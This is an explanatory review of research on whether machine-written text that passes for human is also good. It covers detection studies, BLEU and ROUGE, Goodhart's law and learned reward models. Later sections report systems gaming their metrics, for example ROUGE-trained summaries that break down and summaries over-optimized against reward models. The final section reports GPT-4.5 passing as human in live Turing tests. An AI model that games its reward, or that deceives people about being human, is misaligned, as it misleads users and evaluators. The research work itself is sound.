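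That result is weaker evidence of human failure than it looks. Many of the studies published only an overall percentage, so Ramos calculated each interval as if every rater were a single observation. Under this method, raters who are right 60% of the time count as better than chance only if there are at least 97 of them, and raters who are right 55% of the time only if there are at least 385. Only five of the 21 text studies had at least 97 raters.

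Counting every judgement separately would also have been wrong, since the guesses are not independent. But the method discards most of the information a small panel can provide. The table lists five of the studies, with intervals calculated in Ramos's way.

| Texts | Raters | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives in Hungarian | 576 | 66% | 62–70% |
| Surgery manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 20 | 54% | 33–73% |
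| Medical school application statements | 17 | 56% | 34–76% |
| Physical therapy application statements | 2 | 97% and 99% | 33–100% |
| A poem, judged by expert poets | 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

The two raters of physical therapy statements made hardly any mistakes, but their study is among the 22 that did not beat chance because a panel of two is too small to do so. The surgeons' 54% accuracy on full manuscripts is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from below chance to nearly 75%.

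Ramos did not combine the studies into one estimate because they differed too much in design, readers and outcomes. The review therefore supports saying that average accuracy in these experiments was often close to 50%, but it does not show that the readers in the other 22 cases had no skill, or that people in general have none.

The Hungarian result shows that a large group of ordinary readers can beat chance on narrative text. But having 2,500 words in their own field did little to help experienced surgeons, so neither length nor knowledge of the subject guarantees success. The two sets of application statements are nearly the same genre, and the judges in both studies assess real applicants, but accuracy differed by about 40 points. The models and prompts may explain this difference, though Ramos's table does not list them.

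### A news experiment with few human texts

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Can Humans Tell?* that readers could not tell machine-written news from human-written news. In 2,318 judgements, 1,054 people rated short pieces of news on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The machine texts came from six models, the most recent being GPT-4o, from 2024. Average ratings for human and machine text were almost identical, and no model's ratings stood out.

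However, about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgements divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing. With so few, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which corresponds to readers being right about 58% of the time. The test would probably have missed a weaker ability to tell human from machine writing. Loth and colleagues chose this mix to compare the models with one another, and they acknowledge that a balanced design would be stronger.

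The reported counts also conflict. According to the paper, each participant judged between 5 and 87 texts, with a median of 12. But 1,054 people judging at least five texts each would have produced at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the reported total. Until someone explains the difference, the study provides little evidence that people can't tell who wrote a text.

Two of the study's secondary findings fit the other experiments better. People who said they knew more about fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). Accuracy also rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. Such fatigue would matter more when participants read chapters instead of snippets.

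### Software, stories and whole books

Software's lead over the average reader in judging who wrote a text has grown much larger since 2019. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document and simply asked them to judge who wrote it. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, roughly the level of Clark and colleagues' trained crowd workers. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

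On the full collection of 36,427 documents, which averaged 751 words, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the entirely machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram identified the same share and flagged no human texts. The collection included fiction, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories too recent for the models to have seen in training. Machine stories from 2026 therefore still differ detectably from human ones, although an August 2026 news report on short stories was headlined with the claim that people cannot tell them apart.

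The models can fall for misleading clues, as people do. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used that argument on human drafts that a machine had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared 120 essays from four versions of ChatGPT with essays by 240 people on the same question. The machine essays used a more varied vocabulary on all six of their measures, and the two newest versions differed most from the human writers. In earlier experiments that Kendro and colleagues summarise, readers, including trained linguists, often failed to tell machine text from human text. A model's writing can therefore become less like human writing in ways that software easily measures but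 readers miss.

*StoryScope* (2026) compared human and machine fiction using 10,272 story prompts, each with one human story and five by language models, and described every story by 304 narrative features. Machine stories could be told apart from human ones by their narrative choices alone, with the surface style removed. Style is easier to disguise than narrative choices. In an experiment the paper cites, further training on human writing cut the detection rate for machine fiction from 97% to 3%.

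Publishers already make decisions based on this kind of evidence. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a check flagged about 78% of it as machine-generated. Two months later, critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Many people mocked *Granta*, which had published the story, for asking Claude whether a machine had written it. The writer was cleared of misconduct.

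Some evidence about whole books comes from readers outside experiments. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected a machine author. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews raised this suspicion. The share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category.

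Nobody knows who wrote these books, so we can't calculate how often the reviewers are right. Some reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Others cite evidence that one-way reading tests don't provide, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist, artificial-looking pictures, or passages in the format of a ChatGPT answer.

### How far one pass rate carries over

The choice of human texts can reverse which models are easier to detect. In *ArguGPT* (2023), 43 experienced readers of English learners' essays tried to tell those essays from machine-written ones, and they were right 65% of the time. They identified the newer models' essays more accurately than GPT-2's, because they mistook GPT-2's clumsy essays for weak student work, which was familiar to them. In the GPT-3 tests, where the human texts were professional news articles, the weaker models were easier to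 detect.

It also matters that the readers know they are in a test. In one study in Ramos's review, 21 women held typed conversations with either a person or a machine. Those who had heard beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. The groups were very small, and conversation differs from reading. But readers in every Turing-style test get the same warning, because they are asked whether a machine wrote the text. Someone reading a magazine would probably notice less, so accuracy in a test may overstate how often people notice machine text in ordinary life.

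An old pass rate could also be too high or too low for today's readers and systems. Untrained readers got worse at identifying machine text as models grew from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Since then, some people have learned to recognize machine text by editing it for years, but a new model can suddenly make their cues unreliable, as o1-pro did for one of Russell and colleagues' five readers.

Researchers can generalise a pass rate only across the conditions they varied. A test with one prompt doesn't show what the pass rate would be with a better one. If crowd workers score 50% on the first 100 words of a story, researchers can fairly conclude only that quick, untrained readers can't identify that model's openings at those settings. The result may not hold for an editor who reads the whole story and has a reason to look for later errors.

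## Whether text that passes for human is also good

Even if a pass rate held for every reader, it would measure only their guesses about authorship. To learn whether passing is evidence of quality, researchers need both guesses and quality ratings for the same texts. Few experiments collect both, and the two results often conflict.

### Product reviews, classifiers and overlap scores

*Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton et al., 2019) compared ways of ranking 12 text generators. Eleven were trained on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films, and one was a general language model from Google. The researchers mixed 150 reviews from each system with 1,800 real ones. Then 900 Mechanical Turk workers each labeled 20 reviews as real or fake, so every review got five labels.

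The workers correctly identified 79% of the real reviews and 54% of the machine-written ones, so nearly half the machine-written reviews passed as human. The workers did not agree much with one another, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the systems by how often their reviews fooled the workers. They compared this ranking with the rankings from seven trained classifiers and four overlap scores, including BLEU and ROUGE. For the overlap scores, they matched each generated review against the ten real reviews most similar to it.

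The overlap scores tended to rank the systems in the same order as the workers did, and BLEU came closest. Most of the classifiers' rankings correlated negatively with the workers', and none correlated positively. The classifiers put the GANs near the top, while the workers and the overlap scores put them near the bottom. These GANs included LeakGAN, even though its news sentences had passed for human more than half the time in its own questionnaire.

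Differences in output diversity explain much of the reversal. The systems with the least diverse output fooled the workers most often and the classifiers least often. The classifiers had trained on thousands of reviews from each system and could learn its recurring patterns, whereas each worker saw about ten machine reviews in all.

Gârbacea and colleagues concluded that overlap scores are a better choice than trained classifiers for judging individual texts when comparable human texts exist. They also doubted that fooling a classifier is the right goal for a text generator. But the workers judged only whether a review looked real, not how good it was. BLEU measured how much the review's wording resembled real reviews, so the agreement between BLEU and the workers isn't surprising. The result supports BLEU as a rough predictor of whether text passes for human, which is consistent with its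 poor record of matching quality ratings.

### Short stories with both measures

Researchers at Villanova University collected guesses and ratings for short fiction in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In the published version, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by an AI system, according to MITSMR Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. An earlier preprint reported 1,498 participants for this experiment, and dpa reported nearly 2,000. The researchers told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had.

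Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also rated stories higher on both measures when they believed a person had written them. In two further experiments, for which the preprint lists 905 participants, people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing who had written each.

The AI stories passed for human and also got better ratings. But different people did the guessing and the rating, so the experiments can't show whether a reader who takes a story for human also likes it more. Each side also had only three stories, so one weak human story could have given the AI stories their higher ratings.

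According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI. He asked readers whether a human or an AI wrote each story and how good it was. Readers could not reliably tell the AI stories from the human ones, and they preferred the AI stories. This test also used very few texts, and its readers had chosen to take part.

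Passing for human does not always come with better ratings. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, participants judged short weight-loss messages. They took half of the AI messages for human ones but rated the human-written messages slightly more helpful, by 0.15 standard deviations.

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how readers' guesses about who wrote a text relate to their ratings of it. The researchers gave 100 German students one topic each and 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote stories on the same 100 topics. Each of 380 readers then read one story and rated it. The researchers mentioned AI only afterwards, when they asked how strongly the reader agreed that a computer program had written the story.

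| Rating (1 to 7) | Student stories | ChatGPT stories | Correlation with suspecting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed in the story | 4.90 | 4.65 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyed it | 4.89 | 4.94 | −0.13 |
| Found it moving or thought-provoking | 3.59 | 3.59 | −0.07 |
| Found it novel | 3.99 | 4.08 | −0.06 |
| Thought a professional had written it | 3.34 | 3.28 | −0.43 |

Readers suspected AI slightly more when the story was ChatGPT's (4.52 against 4.23), but not significantly so. The ratings differed significantly only in that readers found the students' stories more absorbing. Appel and colleagues attributed this to the students' heavier use of personal pronouns, especially "I" and "me", which draw a reader into a character's point of view.

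The correlations in the last column are weak, except for the one with professional authorship. If two readers differ in how strongly they suspect AI, the conversion used earlier for BLEU implies that the less suspicious one would be more absorbed about 56% of the time and would enjoy the story more about 54% of the time. The correlations for novelty and for being moved could easily be due to chance.

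Even the correlation of −0.43 reflects readers' beliefs more than the stories themselves. Readers who thought a story was professional tended to think a person wrote it, but readers found ChatGPT's stories as professional as the students'. The order of the questions also doesn't settle what caused the correlation. Readers who enjoyed a story may have guessed that a person wrote it because they were reluctant to credit a machine.

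### Text that passes but is dull or false

The 2019 product reviews show how little a pass can guarantee. A review should report someone's experience of a product, but no system had used any of the products, so every machine review that passed was false in this sense. Nine of the 12 systems received no information about which product to review. The workers could not check any of this from the text, and their question did not require them to.

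Porter and Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, to write short poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it produced for each. In one experiment, participants read five real poems by one of the poets and the five imitations, and did slightly worse than chance when they tried to tell them apart. In another, participants rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, originality and rhythm, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's.

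The computer scientist Ernest Davis then read all 100 poems and reported in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that he found almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the machine's 50. An imitation of Allen Ginsberg praises art as a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope". One of the Chaucer imitations was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers who took it for human writing were responding to Chaucer's own words, though the machine had supplied them.

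The machine's poems were also easy to tell from the real ones. Davis proposed labelling a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. This rule is right about 88% of the time on both sets. Five of its six mistakes on the real poems are sonnets by Shakespeare. Participants did worse than chance because they had the wrong idea of what AI poetry looks like, and Davis expects a few labelled examples would have corrected this.

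Davis's verdict on quality is one critic's opinion, and the participants' average rating contradicts it. Porter and Machery's explanation, which Davis accepts, is that the machine's poems are easier to follow. Participants complained more often that a human poem "doesn't make sense" than that a machine poem didn't, and about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis thinks it may be perfectly reasonable for them to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem, but he still considers the real Whitman poem far better than its imitation. He also suspects that more accessible poets, such as Longfellow or Kipling, would have done better against the machine.

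This disagreement is about whose judgement defines quality, and it long predates language models. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell, whom Davis quotes, the students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne. Ratings from casual readers measure what those readers enjoy on one reading, and a study that calls this "quality" should say so.

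In their "digital poet" test, Tohar and colleagues collected guesses about whether a human or a machine wrote the poems, but no ratings of the poems. The guesses were at chance level, which the researchers say does not show that the poems equal human ones in literary value. The model had spent seven months in a workshop with expert critics, who never managed to teach it consistent rhyme and metre in Hebrew, so the result is little evidence about formal verse. A commercial publisher later released a collection of the poems, which is some evidence of merit, but the publisher knew a machine had written them, and a book by a machine has novelty value.

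### Text that software identifies but readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) sets a higher standard for the human writing by recruiting 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They all received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the content. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

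The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the original author's style. No writer judged their own work.

| Readers and question | Chose AI, prompted models | Chose AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
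| MFA writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The shares for the prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which look more extreme than the shares themselves. For example, the odds ratio for the writers' view of quality is 0.13, which is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. This corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt about 27% of the time.

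Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written and none of the human ones, but general readers judged the prompted excerpts better written than the work of trained writers.

The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.08, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.41 among the MFA writers. Their preference is therefore a slight lean across many people and would be a poor guide to what any one of them would choose. The *New York Times* found a similar lean in a blind quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues mention, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

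These results apply to short pastiches. The fine-tuned model was compared with imitations that the MFA writers produced for $75 each, not with Han Kang's or Rushdie's own writing, and it did not have to sustain a plot. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers judged the fine-tuned excerpt better written more than half the time, but these readers included about seven general readers for every MFA writer.

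Readers can also mark a text down for features that suggest a human writer, such as careless mistakes. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people rated ten pairs of texts, each with one human and one AI text. Ratings did not differ for six pairs, and the AI text was rated higher in three. The human texts in those three were informal, with obvious typing mistakes and unfinished sentences.

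### Ratings that change with the label

Readers can rate the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. The Villanova readers rated stories higher when told that a person had written them. Porter and Machery found that participants gave lower ratings to poems they were told were AI-generated, but higher ratings to poems that actually were AI-generated. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that readers gave poor ratings to stories labeled as AI-written, whether a program or a person wrote them.

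Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured the effect on what readers do as well as what they say. All 654 participants read the first part of one GPT-4 story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew that ChatGPT had. Before the ending, the researchers asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing work they would do, to read the rest. Readers had a reason to answer honestly because some of them actually had to give up the money or do the work.

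The AI label lowered the story's average rating by 0.28 standard deviations. Readers who saw it found the story less authentic, less atmospheric and less deserving of publication in a literary journal. The label did not significantly change how long people read or what they would give up for the ending. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under either label, although those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower.

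In the Würzburg experiment by Appel and colleagues, student and ChatGPT stories differed significantly on only one rating, by 0.21 standard deviations, so the label effect can be larger than the effect of the actual author. If an experiment asks readers to guess who wrote a text before they rate it, those who suspect AI may lower their ratings because of the suspicion, and passing for human will then seem to predict quality. Appel and colleagues avoided most of this problem by mentioning AI last.

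### Whether passing with experts says more

Passing for human may still be informative when the readers are skilled. They notice clichés and stock phrases, so a text that passes has at least avoided those. The MFA writers' choices partly support this. Among the prompted excerpts, the higher an excerpt's Pangram score, the less likely the writers were to choose it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that link. Fine-tuning removed most of the detectable patterns, and the writers then preferred the AI excerpt on quality about 58% of the time, up from about 27%.

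That evidence is limited because Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI excerpts and no human ones, so its score almost matched whether a human or an AI wrote each excerpt. The writers may have disliked the prompted excerpts for reasons unrelated to what the detector picks up. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, too few to show whether detectability still mattered among them.

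The fine-tuned excerpts also show that a text that has lost its machine habits can be a very good imitation of a style but only slightly better writing. The MFA writers chose these excerpts 74% of the time for style but 58% of the time for quality (confidence interval roughly 52% to 63%).

The kind of expertise also matters, since literary training seems to help people judge how good a text is, while experience with AI seems to help them judge who wrote it. In the Villanova preprint, people who said they knew AI well guessed authorship more accurately, but people who said they knew fiction well did not. Porter and Machery found no benefit from experience with poetry. In the Würzburg experiment, heavy users of ChatGPT rated its stories as more likely to be by AI than the students' stories, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, while light users made no distinction. The five accurate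 readers in the study by Russell and colleagues also used language models regularly for writing.

Thus, when readers who know AI writing well judge a text to be human, that is evidence that it lacks the habits they have learned to spot. Some of those habits are faults, such as clichés, but others are harmless, such as naming a character Emily or Sarah. The same judgment from literary readers who seldom use AI is weaker evidence, because they may miss even obvious habits. The MFA writers judged every pair blind, so they could have directly tested the connection between passing for human and being good, but the researchers did not ask them which excerpt they thought a machine had written.

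## What happens when systems are tuned to these measures

A measure that tracks quality among existing systems can stop tracking it once developers select or train systems for a high score. Suppose a score is the sum of a text's quality and its use of stock phrases. Among ordinary systems, quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and phrase use has one of 3. If the two are independent, the score correlates with quality at 0.96. Developers then look for ways to raise the score, and adding stock phrases is easier than improving the writing. If the standard deviation among the new systems is 2 points for quality and 10 for phrase use, the correlation falls to 0.20, although the formula for the score is the same. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

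Gaming a measure means changing a system just to raise its score. People misread a sound score when they claim more than it supports. Preventing gaming usually means changing the test, while correcting a misreading means narrowing the claim or collecting more evidence for it.

### Equal BLEU scores for good and bad text

Papers on text GANs relied heavily on BLEU, including the LeakGAN paper, which claimed an advance in generating long text. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) tested whether BLEU drops when text gets worse. They took a collection of real sentences and removed whole topics, deleted words, or swapped words. BLEU fell when words were swapped, but it changed little when words were deleted and did not detect the missing topics.

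They then trained eight GANs and an ordinary language model on 600,000 short sentences. Three raters scored each of 200 sentences per system from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. The table also gives a Fréchet distance. To compute it, a separate neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance measures how much the average and spread of these lists differ between real and generated sentences, so lower is better.

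| System | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.204 | 0.273 | 3.37 |
| Conv-LSTM GAN | 0.197 | 1.464 | 1.40 |
| SeqGAN variant | 0.225 | 0.316 | 3.49 |
| LeakGAN variant | 0.219 | 0.400 | 2.47 |
| Real sentences | not reported | not reported | 4.27 |

Four of the eight GANs had a higher BLEU than the language model. Only one of those four also had a higher human rating, and its lead of 0.12 was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.22. The Conv-LSTM GAN almost tied with the language model on BLEU, although it generated the sentence "the children is at a red man man white whiteing". The LeakGAN variants were simplified, so the experiment did not directly test the original system.

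These systems share similar numbers of word sequences with real text, but their BLEU scores don't show that they write equally well, because the scores leave out most of what the raters noticed. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues recommend reporting several metrics together, because each one misses different faults. The Fréchet distance, for example, misses most word swaps, which BLEU detects.

Researchers in this field also tended to report only a system's best run. Training starts from random numbers, so the same design can get different scores. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that eight runs of one design averaged a BLEU of 38.95 out of 100 and the best reached 39.37. Reporting only the best run would have added 0.42 points with no improvement in the design. Semeniuta and colleagues found GANs much less stable than the language model, and the GANs' best results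 usually came from a lucky start.

As a safeguard, they give every system the same budget of 100 tuning trials, retrain the best configuration seven times, and report the average and the spread. Under this procedure, no GAN was convincingly better than the language model. The settings selected by tuning also tended to be ones where GAN training changed the initial language model very little.

### Temperature, self-BLEU and the sweep

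A developer can raise a system's BLEU without retraining it by lowering the temperature. Caccia and colleagues demonstrated this kind of gaming on an artificial test from the SeqGAN paper. In this test, a fixed language model stands in for the true source of text, and a system gets a lower, better score the more probable its output is under that model. The best published GAN in their comparison scored 6.91, and an ordinary language model scored 9.40 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved the language model's score to 5.50. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, but it only repeated a single sequence.

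Zhu and colleagues had proposed self-BLEU to detect such repetition. It applies BLEU to a system's own output:

self-BLEU(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ BLEU(W, S without W), summed over every sentence W in S.

Self-BLEU scores each generated sentence against all the others, so it is higher when a system repeats itself. In a test on image captions, LeakGAN had both the highest BLEU-5, at 0.230, and the highest self-BLEU-5, at 0.780. The ordinary language model scored 0.189 and 0.408 on the same measures. LeakGAN did better on BLEU-5 but its captions were less varied, so the two scores aren't enough to tell which system is better overall.

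Caccia and colleagues solved this problem with a temperature sweep. They generated text from each system at a series of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each system a curve instead of a single point. One system is better than another if it has higher quality at the same diversity. If a new method only moves along the old system's curve, changing the old system's temperature would achieve the same result.

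| News sentences | BLEU-5 (quality) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At a temperature of 0.8, the language model beat LeakGAN on both BLEU and diversity. It had a much higher BLEU than SeqGAN but was less diverse, so neither won on both measures. Over the whole temperature sweep, the language model had a better trade-off than every GAN. Caccia and colleagues gave their own GAN 300 tuning trials and the language model a sixth as many, so a lack of tuning for the GAN doesn't explain the result.

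Semeniuta and colleagues found that Self-BLEU also did not detect the removal of whole topics. Caccia and colleagues therefore repeated the sweep with two other measures: how probable the generated text is under a model of real text, and how well a model trained on the generated text predicts real text. The language model again performed best.

The sweep also showed that matching the BLEU score of human writing is a poor goal. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the language model's BLEU equalled that of real news, its sentences often made little sense. To get good sentences consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real news. Hashimoto and colleagues found with headlines that lowering the temperature can inflate human ratings too.

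Later GANs did better. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained one that performed about as well as an ordinary language model, and *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) reported GANs that compared favourably with ordinary training on three tasks. *ColdGANs* also reported a weakness in the classifiers that GANs train against, which work like automatic readers in a Turing-style test. A classifier trained on a generator's summaries sampled at temperature 1 gave human summaries a 79% probability of being human on average, and gave the same generator's summaries at temperature 0 a probability of 76%. Training a classifier on several temperatures at once corrected most of this error, but it then gave human summaries a lower probability of being human.

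### Training directly on BLEU or ROUGE

Developers can also use the score itself as the training goal. Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference text. In reinforcement learning, the system instead generates its own texts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Google's engineers applied this to a translation system that they had already trained in the ordinary way. For a source sentence X with reference Y*, they maximised the expected score

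Σ P(Y | X) × r(Y, Y*), summed over possible translations Y.

Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, the reward r was a variant of BLEU that takes the lower of n-gram precision and n-gram recall. Training also kept a small weight on the ordinary objective.

The table gives the results for English to French. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences from 0, for nonsense, to 6, for a perfect translation.

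| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before training on the score | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after training on the score | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | not reported | 4.82 |

Between the older system and the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. A further training step raised BLEU by another 0.81 points, which at the same rate should have added about 0.14 to the human rating, but the rating fell by 0.02. Google's engineers suggested that the sample was small, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what raters value. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. The engineers left the training step out of their tests on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved the translations.

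The damage was much clearer in summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) compared three ways of training a system to summarise news articles: ordinary training, training rewarded only for ROUGE-L, and a mixture of both. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training goal | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
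|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE-L had the best overlap scores and the worst ratings. Its summary of a Formula One report breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary version's summary. ROUGE-L rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference and does not penalize unfinished sentences. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, nearly every summary ran to the maximum length and many stopped abruptly. Another paper, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), omits the ROUGE-only system's scores from its comparison because the system's summaries were so hard to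 read.

Optimising the score did help when something else also constrained the writing. The mixed version beat the ordinary one on ROUGE and human ratings, though its lead in readability was only 0.28 points. The system in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* is trained with reinforcement learning to choose which sentences of the article to rewrite, and crowd workers preferred its summaries to an earlier system's for relevance and readability. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) reports a similar gain from rewarding ROUGE along with two other scores, one for covering the important points and one for following from the article. The human tests in these last two papers don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the older systems used for comparison differed in other ways too.

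### Rewards learned from human judgements

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, studied how far one can optimize a score before it stops reflecting quality. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to compare it with a summary by the post's author. Choosing by ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries. Quality peaked early and at a much lower level than when they chose with a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two summaries people will prefer.

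ROUGE was also less useful on better systems. When it compared two summaries from a model with ordinary training, about 57% of the time it ranked higher the one people preferred. For a model trained on human feedback, it did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The reward model was a better target. People preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained on it to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger with ordinary training. Some of this advantage came from the longer summaries that models trained on the reward model wrote.

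However, Stiennon and colleagues found that reward models fail in the same way when systems are trained too hard against them. As they trained systems harder against an early reward model, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, until higher rewards tended to go to summaries that people liked less. They also found that the smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even in a forum where people tell stories and do not ask for advice. A system trained on this reward could learn to add the question every time. Language models that grade long texts also have biases that a system could exploit.

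Their main safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The system's reward for a summary y is

R(y) = r(y) − β × log(P_new(y) / P_old(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score, P_old and P_new are the probabilities of the summary before and after this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A strange summary that the original model would almost never write then needs a very high score to be worth producing. They also kept collecting new human comparisons and checked that the people making them agreed with the researchers, which they did 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

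### Raising the pass rate of a Turing-style test

Researchers can easily raise a pass rate by choosing which texts readers see. If 30% of a system's stories would pass for human, a researcher who generates five stories for each prompt and can recognise the best would have a passing story for 83% of prompts, without changing the system.

Studies of poetry suggest that the effect of human selection or editing varies. Köbis and Mossink compared GPT-2 poems produced with and without human intervention. According to *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), readers had great difficulty identifying the poems that people had helped with, but *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes the differences between the two conditions as small. The latter paper also summarises an experiment in which readers could not tell human haiku from machine haiku, and rated machine haiku with human intervention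 the most beautiful. That result is evidence about a person and a machine working together. To make a claim about the system alone, researchers need to draw its texts at random, or at least report how many they discarded and why.

Selection can also exploit readers' mistakes. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether a person or a machine had written profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. Readers were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither paying them for accuracy nor giving them immediate feedback made a noticeable difference. They tended to make the same mistakes, such as taking family topics and the first person as signs of a human writer, although these were about equally common in human and machine profiles.

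Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict these judgements and used it to choose among machine-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the chosen profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.6% of the unselected ones and 51.7% of the profiles people had written. The software chose profiles that matched readers' expectations, so the 14-point gain is not evidence of better writing.

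The same experiments suggest that asking readers about specific faults can be a safeguard. A separate group of 1,300 people marked whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, without having to guess who wrote it. A rule that labelled a profile as machine-written if at least a third of its raters marked either fault was right 58.8% of the time. That is still low, but it beat the direct guesses, and the answers also give some information about quality.

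Instructions to the model can change the pass rate even more. In the live Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of conversations when its instructions included a persona, and in 36% when they only told it to convince the other person that it was human. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 56% and 38%.

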